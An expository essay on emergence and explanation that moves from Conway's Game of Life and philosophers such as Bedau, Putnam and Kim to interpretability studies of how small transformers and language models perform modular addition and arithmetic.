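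We could start with the update rule and the starting grid, and work forward tick by tick to derive every coincidence between A and B. This explanation is reductive because it derives what the whole does from its smallest parts and their laws. We could also explain the coincidences by saying that gliders sometimes form, pass over A, and reach B 25 × 4 = 100 ticks later. This explanation is emergent, in a loose sense, because it cites a pattern that no single cell has.

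The glider answer explains more about the regularity, including the delay and why the correlation runs from A to B. It also implies that placing a pattern that destroys gliders between the two cells should remove most of the excess, while rearranging cells far from the path should not. But the glider answer depends on the rule, because the rule is why gliders move. The rule also explains why no pattern could make the same trip in 90 ticks, since Conway proved that nothing crosses empty space diagonally faster than one cell every four ticks.

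### Supervenience and two kinds of emergence

Philosophers say that one set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. Facts about gliders supervene on facts about cells, because two grids that agree on every cell also agree on every glider. In the same way, two copies of a network with the same weights and the same input agree on every feature and circuit. But supervenience doesn't guarantee that the high-level facts are easy to work out from the low-level ones.

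The philosopher Mark Bedau built a definition around that difficulty in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rule and the conditions acting on the system, but only by simulation. His example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five living cells. It grows and throws off debris so irregularly that Conway had followed it for 460 ticks without learning its fate. Gardner later reported that it settles down after 1,103 ticks, having sent out six gliders. As far as anyone knows, one can find this out only by running it. Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system to derive a weakly emergent state.

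A lone glider fails this test. Simulating four ticks shows that its shape repeats, and from then on a formula gives its position, because it moves n cells diagonally in 4n ticks. Bedau does count producing a glider quickly as a weakly emergent property. One of his random starting grids had produced no glider after 115 ticks, while a glider was emerging from another by tick 26. In general, nobody can tell whether a grid will produce a glider quickly without running it.

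Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the need to simulate isn't enough, because large-scale states with no pattern at all would then count as emergent too. She also requires that a shorter description can capture the large-scale states. Weak emergence then includes a version of the simplicity claim. The network that memorised random labels would not qualify, since its answers have no shorter description.

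Strong emergence is the much bolder idea that a property can supervene on the parts but have causal powers that no combination of the parts' powers accounts for. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers from about 25 years earlier as scientific evidence. Such a power would also be a brute fact, so anyone who accepts the principle of sufficient reason should be suspicious of it.

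Nobody needs strong emergence to describe what a neural network does. If a feature had causal power beyond that of the activations that make it up, some later activation would differ from the number that the weights and the arithmetic give. People run the same weights on different machines all the time, and apart from rounding the numbers agree. (Philosophers who defend strong emergence mostly have conscious experience in mind, which is a separate question. The "emergent abilities" of language models, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, are separate again.)

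Schmickl (2022) disagrees about Life itself. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, he found that simple large-scale models predicted Life well once he had fitted them to simulation data, whereas a model that worked upwards from the small scale failed. Such a model can fail if it treats all cells as independent. If a tenth of the cells start alive, it gives an expected density of 4.8% after one tick, 0.7% after two and 0.003% after three, so almost no living cells should remain. In real grids, living cells persist because they cluster into stable blocks and oscillators. The error comes from assuming independence. The simulations that refute the estimate only apply the cell rule to each cell, so they give no evidence of an additional power.

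### When an explanation is longer than the rules

ARC uses Life to show that explanations in terms of a system's parts can be complicated even when the parts are simple. Christiano estimates that perhaps 200 bits are enough to write down the game, but a particular correlation might depend on the behaviour of one pattern of 250 cells, and there is no upper limit to the gap. Conway showed that streams of gliders can act as signals and other patterns as logic gates, and that these can be combined into a computer that runs any program. So a cell might flash in time with the prime numbers because a machine of many thousands of cells is computing them. The explanation would then have to include the design of the machine, even though the rule of the game is still short.

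Christiano cares about the length of an explanation because it affects how long a search for one would take. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of its behaviour never needed more parameters than that, a blind search through all candidate explanations would take no longer than a blind search for the model itself, and one might hope to learn the explanation during training. It would be too long for a person to read, but a computer could use it. The example of Life undermines this hope, since explanations can be larger than the thing they explain.

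His reply is that search may find them cheaply anyway. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if they form often. In a random grid with a tenth of the cells alive, the chance that a given 5-by-5 block contains one particular glider surrounded by dead cells is

0.1⁵ × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

A glider can head in four directions and has four phases, which makes 16 versions, so a random grid of a million cells should contain about 19 gliders before the first tick. Someone who spends as much computation looking for persistent patterns as the model spends simulating random cells will therefore find gliders about as soon as the model encounters one. Christiano conjectures that, in general, finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He says he has no strong argument for this in the worst case but knows of no compelling counterexample.

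The reply works best for small patterns. A specific arrangement of 250 cells will practically never form by chance. If a correlation depends on such an arrangement, presumably someone put it into the starting grid, and the search has to cover that grid to find it. Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that a machine could find the explanation. Christiano considers an explanation that people can understand a much harder goal than an explanation of any kind.

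Networks differ from Life in one way that favours the simplicity claim. A trained network's fixed rule is its set of weights, which may run to billions of numbers, so there is far more room than in Life for an explanation shorter than the rule. A network's neurons are about as simple as Life's cells, but the example of Life is a reason not to infer a short explanation from simple parts.

### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

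Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) gives the classic argument against the reductionist view that the real explanation is always at the level of the parts, which would make the cells the real explanation and the glider only a convenience. Putnam imagines a cubical peg slightly less than an inch high, and a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, one could list every particle in the board and the peg and deduce from physics that no movement will get the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought this deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The good explanation is that both objects are rigid and that the peg's diagonal, about 1.3 inches, is wider than the round hole. This explanation applies equally to wood and steel, whereas the deduction covers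 a single peg and makes the two relevant facts hard to find among an enormous number of irrelevant ones.

Jerry Fodor extended the point to whole sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have a law that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, paper, shells or entries in a ledger, which have nothing physical in common, so translating the law into physics would produce an endless list of unrelated cases. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that one could therefore reconstruct the rest of science from them. He argued that large collections of particles behave in new ways, and that understanding this behaviour takes research as fundamental as any other.

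In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau compares two patterns in Life that each send out six evenly spaced gliders in the same direction. One is a disorderly heap of cells that happens to do so. The other is a glider gun, a pattern that emits a new glider at regular intervals. The histories of the individual cells fully explain the heap's gliders. The gun has such histories too, but they omit the fact that the same stream would have appeared if the first six gliders had been destroyed, or if a different gun of the same type had been in its place. Bedau concludes that the gun belongs to an objective large-scale structure and the heap doesn't. Fodor disagreed, holding that Life's large-scale regularities do reduce to small-scale ones, as logical constructions out of them. Bedau answers that the arrangements of cells that count as glider guns are as varied as the things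 that count as money.

But Putnam's explanation takes the rigidity of the peg for granted. A peg made of soft butter would go through the round hole, and to explain why wood keeps its shape and butter doesn't, we have to look at how their molecules hold together. A detail makes an explanation worse when changing it would make no difference to the result. Nobody knows in advance which details of a trained network could be changed without affecting its behaviour.

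Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges high-level explanation more directly. Suppose cell B becomes alive as a glider arrives. Exactly three of B's neighbours were alive at the previous tick, which under the rule is sufficient to make B alive. If the glider is a further cause, either it is redundant or it must sometimes override the rule, which never happens. So the cells alone seem to cause B to become alive.

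Bedau replies that the glider just is those cells, arranged in a certain way, so the argument is wrong to treat them as competing causes. An ocean wave that knocks down a sandcastle doesn't compete with its own water molecules. This seems right, but it implies, as Bedau accepts, that the glider has no causal power beyond that of its cells. Kim's argument may also rule out too much. When Life runs on a laptop, its cells are patterns of electric charge, and so are the neurons of a network on a chip. Anyone who denies on Kim's grounds that features cause anything would have to say the same of neurons and weights.

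Philosophers called the new mechanists avoid the choice between levels. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) sets out their view, drawing on Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver and on William Bechtel. To explain a phenomenon, one breaks the system down into parts and operations, works out which part performs which operation, and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon. The parts may contain mechanisms of their own. Williams and colleagues note that a neuron's firing is a simple step in one mechanism and the result of another, the opening and closing of ion channels. The breakdown can stop before physics, at whatever researchers in a given field find unproblematic, which in Life is the update rule.

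On this account, a complete explanation of B's flashes might mention a gun, the gliders it emits, the cells that make up a glider, and B's position relative to the gun. Bechtel advises looking "down, around and up". A mechanist explanation is reductive in that it appeals to parts, but the lowest-level parts are not always the best ones to cite.

This widens what counts as a part in the component claim. A glider is not a fixed set of cells, just as a feature is often a direction in the activations rather than a neuron. The component claim would be true but of little use if only cells and neurons could be parts, and empty if any pattern could be. A reasonable middle position is to count a pattern as a part if intervening on it changes the behaviour as predicted, as when removing a glider removes a flash at B.

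### Irreducible computation and coarser laws

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who has studied automata like Life since the 1980s, calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its future with much less computation than the system itself uses. A planet's motion is not irreducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without working through each day in between. Bedau treats irreducibility and weak emergence as the same thing. If trained networks are irreducible, their parts would still explain their behaviour, but no one could use that explanation to predict the behaviour much faster than by running the network.

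The most instructive evidence on the other side concerns elementary automata. Each is a single row of cells in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced blocks of cells with single larger cells, discarding some of the detail, and searched for a rule that governs the larger cells. They required that running the original automaton and then discarding the detail give the same result as discarding the detail first and then running the new rule.

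Rule 90 provides a simple illustration. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. In symbols, with addition in which 1 + 1 = 0,

sᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ₋₁(t) + sᵢ₊₁(t), and so sᵢ(t+2) = sᵢ₋₂(t) + sᵢ₊₂(t).

If we keep only every second cell and look only at every second tick, the remaining cells still obey rule 90 exactly.

Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with automata from all of Wolfram's classes, including the chaotic and complex ones. At least one was a universal computer, able in principle to run any program. Rule 110 is such a computer, and according to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), it turned into a much simpler and predictable system. A system can therefore be irreducible cell by cell and still follow a simple law at a coarser scale. *Setting the demons loose* argues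 on philosophical grounds that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence.

A coarse law may contain very little information, however. If we label every block 0, the two routes agree trivially because all the detail is gone. A useful law must preserve something that someone wants to know, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's success does not ensure that. A researcher who asks whether a language model will deceive its users needs a description at a scale where deception is visible, and there may be no simple law at that scale.

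Coarse laws also needn't involve anything like a glider. Bedau describes a variant of Life in which a cell is alive at the next tick only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost any starting pattern dense enough to grow at all then spreads into a chaotic "slime" that fills the grid. This regularity is very robust, and the cells and their rule are sufficient for it. But nearly any arrangement of cells would do the same, so a researcher looking for a special group of cells that produces the slime, a "slime circuit", wouldn't find one. People learned of the law by watching simulations, not by studying the slime's parts.

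### From Life to networks

Kästner and Crook want researchers to study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One group of its neurons responds to curves. The circuit that produces this response spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, yet the team could describe it in a few sentences: early filters detect short edges, these combine into lines and rough curves, and those combine into curves. To rule out the possibility that the neurons were recognising particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves with different fills and colours. One researcher then used the description to set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and the replacement responded to images much as the original did.

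Curve detection provides about the best evidence there is for all four claims at once, at least for one behaviour at one level of precision. The reason for the behaviour lies in the network's parts, is far shorter than the weights, and is understood well enough for people to rebuild the circuit. But curve detection is a simple job with a geometrical definition, and it would be rash to assume that a network's more complicated behaviour will break down as cleanly.

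Rabiza applies the same scheme to deep networks generally, and notes that single neurons make poor units because a neuron alone doesn't show how it contributes to the network's behaviour. So researchers have to choose other units, and Williams and colleagues deny that there is one correct choice. They discuss "feature splitting", in which sparse autoencoders with different settings break the same activations into fewer or more features. Many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single true set, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Their view is convincing where the descriptions fit inside one another, as cells, gliders and guns do. It is less helpful when two decompositions make different predictions about the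 same intervention, because then at least one of them is wrong.

Dean Ball is more pessimistic. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he describes neural networks as emergent orders, meaning things that result from human action but not from human design. He takes the term from Friedrich Hayek's work on markets. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone can understand it, so Ball expects limits to how well any network can be explained, even one far simpler than today's leading models. He warns against laws that demand perfect explanations, and he cites Wolfram, who suspects that forcing networks to be understandable would remove the irreducible processes that make them powerful.

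Ball's argument relies heavily on analogy. A structure that nobody designed can still be understood, as the curve detectors show. Ball also doesn't show that trained networks are irreducible in Wolfram's sense. Irreducibility fits a single step of a language model awkwardly, because it concerns how the work of prediction grows as one looks further ahead, and a standard transformer passes each token through the same fixed number of layers. Irreducibility fits better when a model writes thousands of tokens, each depending on the ones before, or acts in a changing environment.

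*The limited upside of interpretability* develops that version, arguing that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there, and that only coarse models are likely to make reliable predictions about new situations. A commenter replied that studying the fine detail may be how one arrives at the coarse prediction. Nobody can foresee the individual moves of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, without running it. But someone who looked inside a similar network and found that it searches ahead and assigns high values to winning positions could guess, before seeing a game, that it plays well.

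## A small network that learned modular addition

In modular addition, counting starts again from zero after the highest number, much as the hours on a clock start again after twelve. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 is the best-known case in which researchers examined the inside of a trained network and described its method. Their account covers the whole network, whereas the account of the curve detectors covers one group of neurons in a much larger network.

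### A delayed success

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on inputs of the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and roughly 225,000 weights. For each input, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is its output. There are 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

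The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on the test sums, as you would expect if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the test sums jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues had reported delayed jumps of this kind in 2022 and called them grokking. Early in training, the network resembled the one that memorised random labels, but it later had a general method.

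### Addition by rotation

The method is trigonometry. Pick a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), which lies on a circle at the angle wa. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. Because 113w is a whole number of turns, any surplus of 113 drops out by itself. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, a table in which the network looks up each input token, supplies cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb.
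2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together, which gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. The final matrix combines the results with stored values for each candidate answer c:
   cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc

The last expression equals 1, the largest value a cosine can take, when c is the right answer, and is smaller for every other c.

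The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. With k = 1, w = 2π/7, or about 51.4°. The embedding gives

cos 3w ≈ −0.9010, sin 3w ≈ 0.4339, cos 5w ≈ −0.2225, sin 5w ≈ −0.9749.

The second step gives

cos 8w ≈ (−0.9010)(−0.2225) − (0.4339)(−0.9749) ≈ 0.6235
sin 8w ≈ (0.4339)(−0.2225) + (−0.9010)(−0.9749) ≈ 0.7818.

Combining these with cos wc and sin wc for each c produces the scores:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
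|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The highest score belongs to 1, which is right, since 8 − 7 = 1.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but with 113 possible answers the runners-up come very close. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2 and the wrong one about 0.01. The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and its score for c is approximately

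Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

where w_k = 2πk/113 and the weights α_k are five fixed numbers.

### Testing the account

That formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

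Nanda and colleagues then altered the network and measured its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The loss is 0 if the network always gives the right answer a probability of 1, and ln 113 ≈ 4.73 if it guesses evenly among the 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
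| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improves its performance. The improvement is good evidence that the account identifies what makes the network accurate, but it also means that the account describes a simpler network than the real one. The difference hardly matters for explaining why the network adds correctly, but it would matter for explaining exactly how confident the network is in each answer.

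This example supports all four claims. The network's parts explain its correct answers. Three trigonometric identities and a handful of numbers take up far less space than 225,000 weights, and less than a list of 12,769 answers. People who remember school trigonometry can follow the calculation. "It adds modulo 113" is shorter still, but it doesn't explain how the network adds.

The account also helps explain the delay. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the error. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from versions of the network saved during training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network was memorising and did not use them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them made the network increasingly worse at the training sums, although test accuracy had barely moved. The rotation method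 was therefore growing alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only at that point.

Memorising takes more weight for every extra sum, while the general method takes the same amount however many sums there are. Consistent with this, networks trained on 60% or more of the sums generalised at once, and networks trained on 10% or 20% never generalised within 40,000 passes. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed a new prediction from a later theory, in which weight decay favours the more efficient of two competing circuits. The prediction was that a network that has grokked can go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. But nobody could have used Nanda and colleagues' measurements to forecast the jump in this network, because the measurements require knowing which frequencies the finished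 network uses.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found a different method in some of them. Nanda and colleagues' method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, has to multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Attention heads are good at this because they scale the information they move by an amount that depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant value in some networks, so the heads could only add.

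Adding the two points on the circle and halving the result gives their midpoint, whose first coordinate is

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2).

The second coordinate is the same with sin(w(a+b)/2) at the end. So the midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half of w(a+b), and all pairs with the same sum share that line. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, hence "pizza". The MLP then doubles the angle, and the score for c comes out as

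|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

The clock's formula does not include the first factor. In the example modulo 7, this factor reduces the winning score for 3 + 5 from 1 to 0.62. It reduces the winning score for 1 + 4 to 0.22, because the points for 1 and 4 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is near the centre.

The two formulas make different predictions, so Zhong and colleagues could test them. In a pizza network, moving a's point slightly should change the scores exactly as moving b's point the same way does. On a measure where 100% means the effects always match, the constant-attention network scored 99% and the standard one 33%. The correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network but not in the standard one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted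 for 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for 75%.

This evidence shows that two networks can both be right every time and still work differently inside. It doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, because it concerns different networks. Zhong and colleagues also built intermediate networks by varying a setting from constant to full attention. Low settings produced pizzas and high settings produced clocks, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks switched at a higher setting. Many networks were neither pizzas nor clocks. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more tangled curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

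Later work has tried to reunite the two methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one algorithm modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. Remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify a number from 0 to 14, because no two numbers in that range share both. The numbers that share one remainder, such as 1 after division by 3, form a class called a coset. Addition modulo a prime such as 59 has no such classes, so each neuron responds to an approximate one, and the answer is the number where these classes overlap. The paper compares clocks and pizzas to different machine code for the same program. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also treats the distinction cautiously, saying only that the two kinds of transformer are "claimed to learn" clocks and pizzas.

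Which description is better depends on the question. The abstract plan describes what the networks have in common, but finding which sums a particular network answers with the least confidence requires the formula with the extra factor.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Neither account explained how the MLP computes its output. According to Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running every input through it, which is the full arithmetic trace again.

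Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure such gaps. The researcher uses an explanation to write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. A record of the program's run, together with an argument that the program is sound, proves the bound. The program could run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes very long and requires no understanding. It could also return 0% immediately, which is a valid bound but a useless one. A good explanation makes it possible to quickly calculate a bound close to the true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program has to assume the worst case.

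They tried this on 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to. Three of their 102 proof strategies illustrate the trade-off:

| Use of the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
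| None: run all 64⁴ inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also check all sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Splitting the network into paths shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Replacing more of the network with simple approximations lowered the guarantee much further, to 28% in one case and to almost nothing in others. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, so a good result depends on the explanation being faithful as well as short.

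Much of the difficulty comes from noise without structure. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looks random. In practice the remainders mostly cancel out, but unless someone can explain why, the program must assume that they all add up in the worst direction. Ten thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case to 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

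They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable explanation for why such errors stay small. If they are right, the existence claim holds for this regularity but the simplicity claim fails, even in a network whose main method is simple. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the errors cancel, but that is the long calculation the explanation was supposed to replace.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of how accurate and how simple a mechanistic explanation is. These proofs don't test whether people can understand the explanation, since a computer can check a proof that no person could follow.

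Yip and colleagues used the method to fill the hole in the pizza account. Let θ = w(a+b)/2, and set aside the factor that depends on a − b. Each neuron takes in cos(θ + φ), where φ is a fixed offset of its own, and turns negative values into zero, an operation written ReLU. It then contributes to the score for c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The offsets are spread almost evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

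∫ ReLU[cos(θ + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c),

with φ running once round the circle. This is the score that the method requires. The proof bounds the MLP's error without running all the inputs, in time proportional to the number of parameters. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in 150 other transformers. They also explained why the logits of pizza networks resemble the clock's more than they should. Extra circles, at twice each main frequency, make up for the pairs of numbers that lie almost opposite each other.

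### Three accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is a group, meaning a collection of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group. Three teams studied small networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements into one. Their accounts all described the same kind of network, whereas the clock and the pizza were found in different kinds.

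Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each rearrangement a into a matrix ρ(a), multiplies the matrices, and scores each candidate c by

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Mathematicians call such a system of matrices a representation. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the clock is a special case. When the team deleted the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product matrix in the main representation, the loss rose from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

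Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, the neurons track cosets, which are sets of rearrangements, such as all those that send object 1 to place 5. The contributions of a and b to a neuron cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to that neuron's coset. With enough neurons, the network can identify the answer by elimination. They found this pattern, at least to some degree, in over 99% of the neurons in 228 networks, and showed that such neurons would produce much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence as a by-product.

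The results of their interventions matched the coset account's predictions. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the sign of both contributions, because the two still cancelled, but fell to zero when they reversed only one. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the coset account was wrong. The results again favoured the coset account. So although the interventions could have refuted it, favourable results were only weak evidence for it.

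Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron shuffles its corners, and that each neuron's weights come from a pair of these vectors. They prove that any weights that show both the representation pattern and the coset pattern must come from such a set. Both earlier teams had therefore found real patterns, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues left the ReLU step unexplained, and the coset description fits many different weights, including some that would perform badly.

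Compact proofs provided a more demanding test. For each of 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the proof based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy. Proofs based on the vector sets guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as running every input. This doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof. But their own account also explains something Chughtai and colleagues had left open, which is why networks learn one representation of the rearrangements much more often than another when both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest vector set for the common one has 5 members and needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rarer one has 10 and needs 100.

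The vector-set account also guarantees nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these depart from the account in definite ways, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. All 100 networks show both of the earlier patterns, so finding a pattern in every network is no sign that one understands any of them completely. Without the proofs, the team might not have noticed how many networks their account failed to cover.

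### Why these frequencies?

None of this explains why the first network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies that differed only in the random seed. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, another 40, 44 and 53, a third 31, 45, 49 and 52, and the last 17, 32, 42 and 51. There are 56 distinct frequencies, so there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five.

The task does not favour any one frequency. Suppose we relabel every number by multiplying it by 3, modulo 113. All the sums remain correct, because 3(a+b) = 3a + 3b, but a wave with frequency 14 in the new labels has frequency 42 in the old ones. Other multipliers can turn 14 into any other frequency. Some combinations of frequencies separate the answers better than others, but no single frequency is better than the rest. This resembles Della Rocca's balance with equal weights, except that the balance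 stays level and the network ends up with particular frequencies. Something besides the task must determine which ones it learns, and the obvious candidates are the random starting weights and the random choice of training sums.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the starting weights of a two-layer network determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and one comes to dominate during training. Which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how far its phases are from the alignment that the method requires. Weight decay later removes the others.

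The random seed, the code and the data together determine the frequencies, so the frequencies are not a brute fact. The seed alone is not a sufficient reason for them, because the same seed can lead to a different result under a different training procedure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for instance, reports that one change to the learning rule made networks rely on more frequencies.

The seed is also a poor explanation for a person, because nobody can look at that number and see why the network ended up with frequency 14. Like the scrambling rule, the recipe is short but hard to understand. The starting strengths and phases explain more. If the competition works as described, a researcher could measure them before training, predict which frequency will win in each neuron, and change the winner by strengthening another. By du Châtelet's standard they are a better reason than the seed,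 though they take longer to state. But they do not support the component claim, because training has overwritten the starting weights, so the reason lies in the network's history rather than in its finished parts.

For rearrangements of five objects, the task does favour some representations, since one that needs 25 neurons is easier to build than one that needs 100. But when Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks from different seeds, the networks still varied in which representations they learned and how many. They found evidence for weak universality, the view that only general principles recur across networks, and against strong universality, the view that similar training always produces the same features and circuits.

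That leaves the question of why different networks use sines and cosines at all. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found them in networks that read their inputs one at a time, and *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found them in networks that learned steadily, without a delay. Dissecting one more network wouldn't explain this. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find sines and cosines just because they can solve the task. The paper objects that existing theory of how frequencies compete starts by breaking the weights down into waves, and so assumes part of what it should explain. It tries instead to work out from the training data which terms dominate the first adjustments to the weights, and to show that these terms select waves. So far the derivation covers a two-layer network trained on sums with some wrong answers mixed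 in.

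## Addition in language models: one algorithm or many small rules

The network that learned addition modulo 113 was trained only on that task. A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and it uses the same weights to process text about unrelated subjects, such as French verbs and tax law. Three research teams have examined the internals of such models to find out how they add or subtract small numbers in one step, without writing out any working. They variously describe the method as many simple rules, a set of rotating dials, and two parallel calculations whose results are combined at the end.

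### Rules that each cover a few sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four openly available models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that covered all four basic operations. To find which components do the arithmetic, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with its activations from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLPs were enough for it to work.

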